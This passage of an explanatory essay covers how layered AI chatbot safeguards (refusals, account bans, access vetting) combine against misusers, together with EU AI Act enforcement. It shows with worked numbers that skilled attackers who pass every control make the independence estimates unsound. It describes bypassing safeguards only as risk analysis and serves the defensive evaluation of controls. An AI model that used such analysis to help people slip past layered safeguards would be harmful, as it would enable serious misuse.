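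The code doesn't require a calculation as specific as the one by Clymer and colleagues. A company may express risk as a word such as "moderate", and the code sets no minimum number of testing hours and no maximum success rate for bypasses. This flexibility is sensible while measurement is so uncertain, but two companies with very different safeguards could both claim to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

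Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

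Better evidence is needed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier review in which none of the companies' model reports met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

### A thousand would-be misusers

A company that has tested each control separately might multiply the results, on the assumption that each control works as well in combination as it does alone. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot. Refusals stop 500, who don't try again. The other 500 each need 20 tries to get what they want, and each try carries a 10 per cent chance of a permanent ban. The chance of avoiding a ban in all 20 tries is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, which leaves 61 people. If the company also vets everyone who wants access and mistakenly admits 5 per cent of the misusers, about 3 remain, so three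 imperfect controls have together stopped 99.7 per cent of the group.

The multiplication assumes that people who get past one control are no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. Suppose instead that 30 of the 1,000 are skilled enough to pass every control. They word their requests like professionals, rarely trigger a flag and have respectable jobs.

Each control's score can stay the same. Refusals still stop 500 people, bans still leave 61 of the other 500, and vetting would still admit 50 of the original 1,000. But the same 30 skilled people are among both the 61 and the 50. Vetting would admit only 20 of the 970 less skilled people, or about 2 per cent, so it would let through perhaps one of the other 31 who escaped a ban.

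| People remaining | Controls fail independently | 30 people pass every control |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After refusals | 500 | 500 |
| After bans | 61 | 61 |
| After vetting | 3 | 31 |

If two controls each let through 10 per cent of attackers, the pair could let through anything from none to 10 per cent. The figure is 1 per cent if the controls fail independently, and 10 per cent if they fail on exactly the same people, because the second control then adds nothing. In that case, a company that assumed independence would underestimate the figure by a factor of ten, and no test of a single control would reveal the error.

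Layers therefore help most when they fail for different reasons. Refusals and text classifiers both depend on what the user writes, so a well-disguised request may get past both. In the restaurant example, a story about a dinner party that fools the chatbot might also fool a manager who reads the conversation. But the story won't help a banned customer if the restaurant recognises their payment card.

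Shah and colleagues recommend combining methods of detection because their failures are "somewhat decorrelated", but note that research on such combinations had not quantified the benefit. Testing the controls together is the safest way to measure it. Clymer and colleagues mostly do this: their testers face refusals and classifiers at once, so any weakness the two share shortens the measured time. Only the estimate of what it takes to replace a banned account comes from a separate team. If people who are good at bypasses are also good at getting new accounts, the calculation will not account for that.

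### The few who remain

The 31 people who get through may account for most of the danger. Suppose that each of the 30 skilled people has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm with the model's help, and each of the other 970 has a 0.1 per cent chance. Without controls, about four attacks would succeed on average, three of them by the skilled group. The controls stop 97 per cent of the people but prevent only about a quarter of the attacks.

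This comparison exaggerates the weakness of the controls if the skilled people could have succeeded without the model. Suppose their chance of success without it would have been 8 per cent, and everyone else's 0.01 per cent. The model then adds 0.6 successful attacks through the skilled group and about 0.9 through everyone else, and the controls prevent roughly 60 per cent of the added harm. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how much the model helps people who already know a lot, and that help may well grow as models improve.

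Averages can hide such a group. If nine testers each need 400 hours to get past the safeguards and a tenth needs only 10, the average is 361 hours, yet a tenth of similar attackers would get through in a day or two. Clymer and colleagues avoid this mistake by keeping the whole spread of times. But they estimate attackers' patience separately from their speed at evading safeguards. If the most patient attackers are also the most skilled, the real risk will be higher than the calculated risk.

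Another classifier of the same kind would do little about the 30 skilled people. A control that relies on different evidence, such as checks by companies that sell DNA, which apply no matter how someone got their instructions, might do more. In Clymer and colleagues' model, outside measures like this lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does, so they reduce the risk even from people who have beaten every safeguard on the chatbot.
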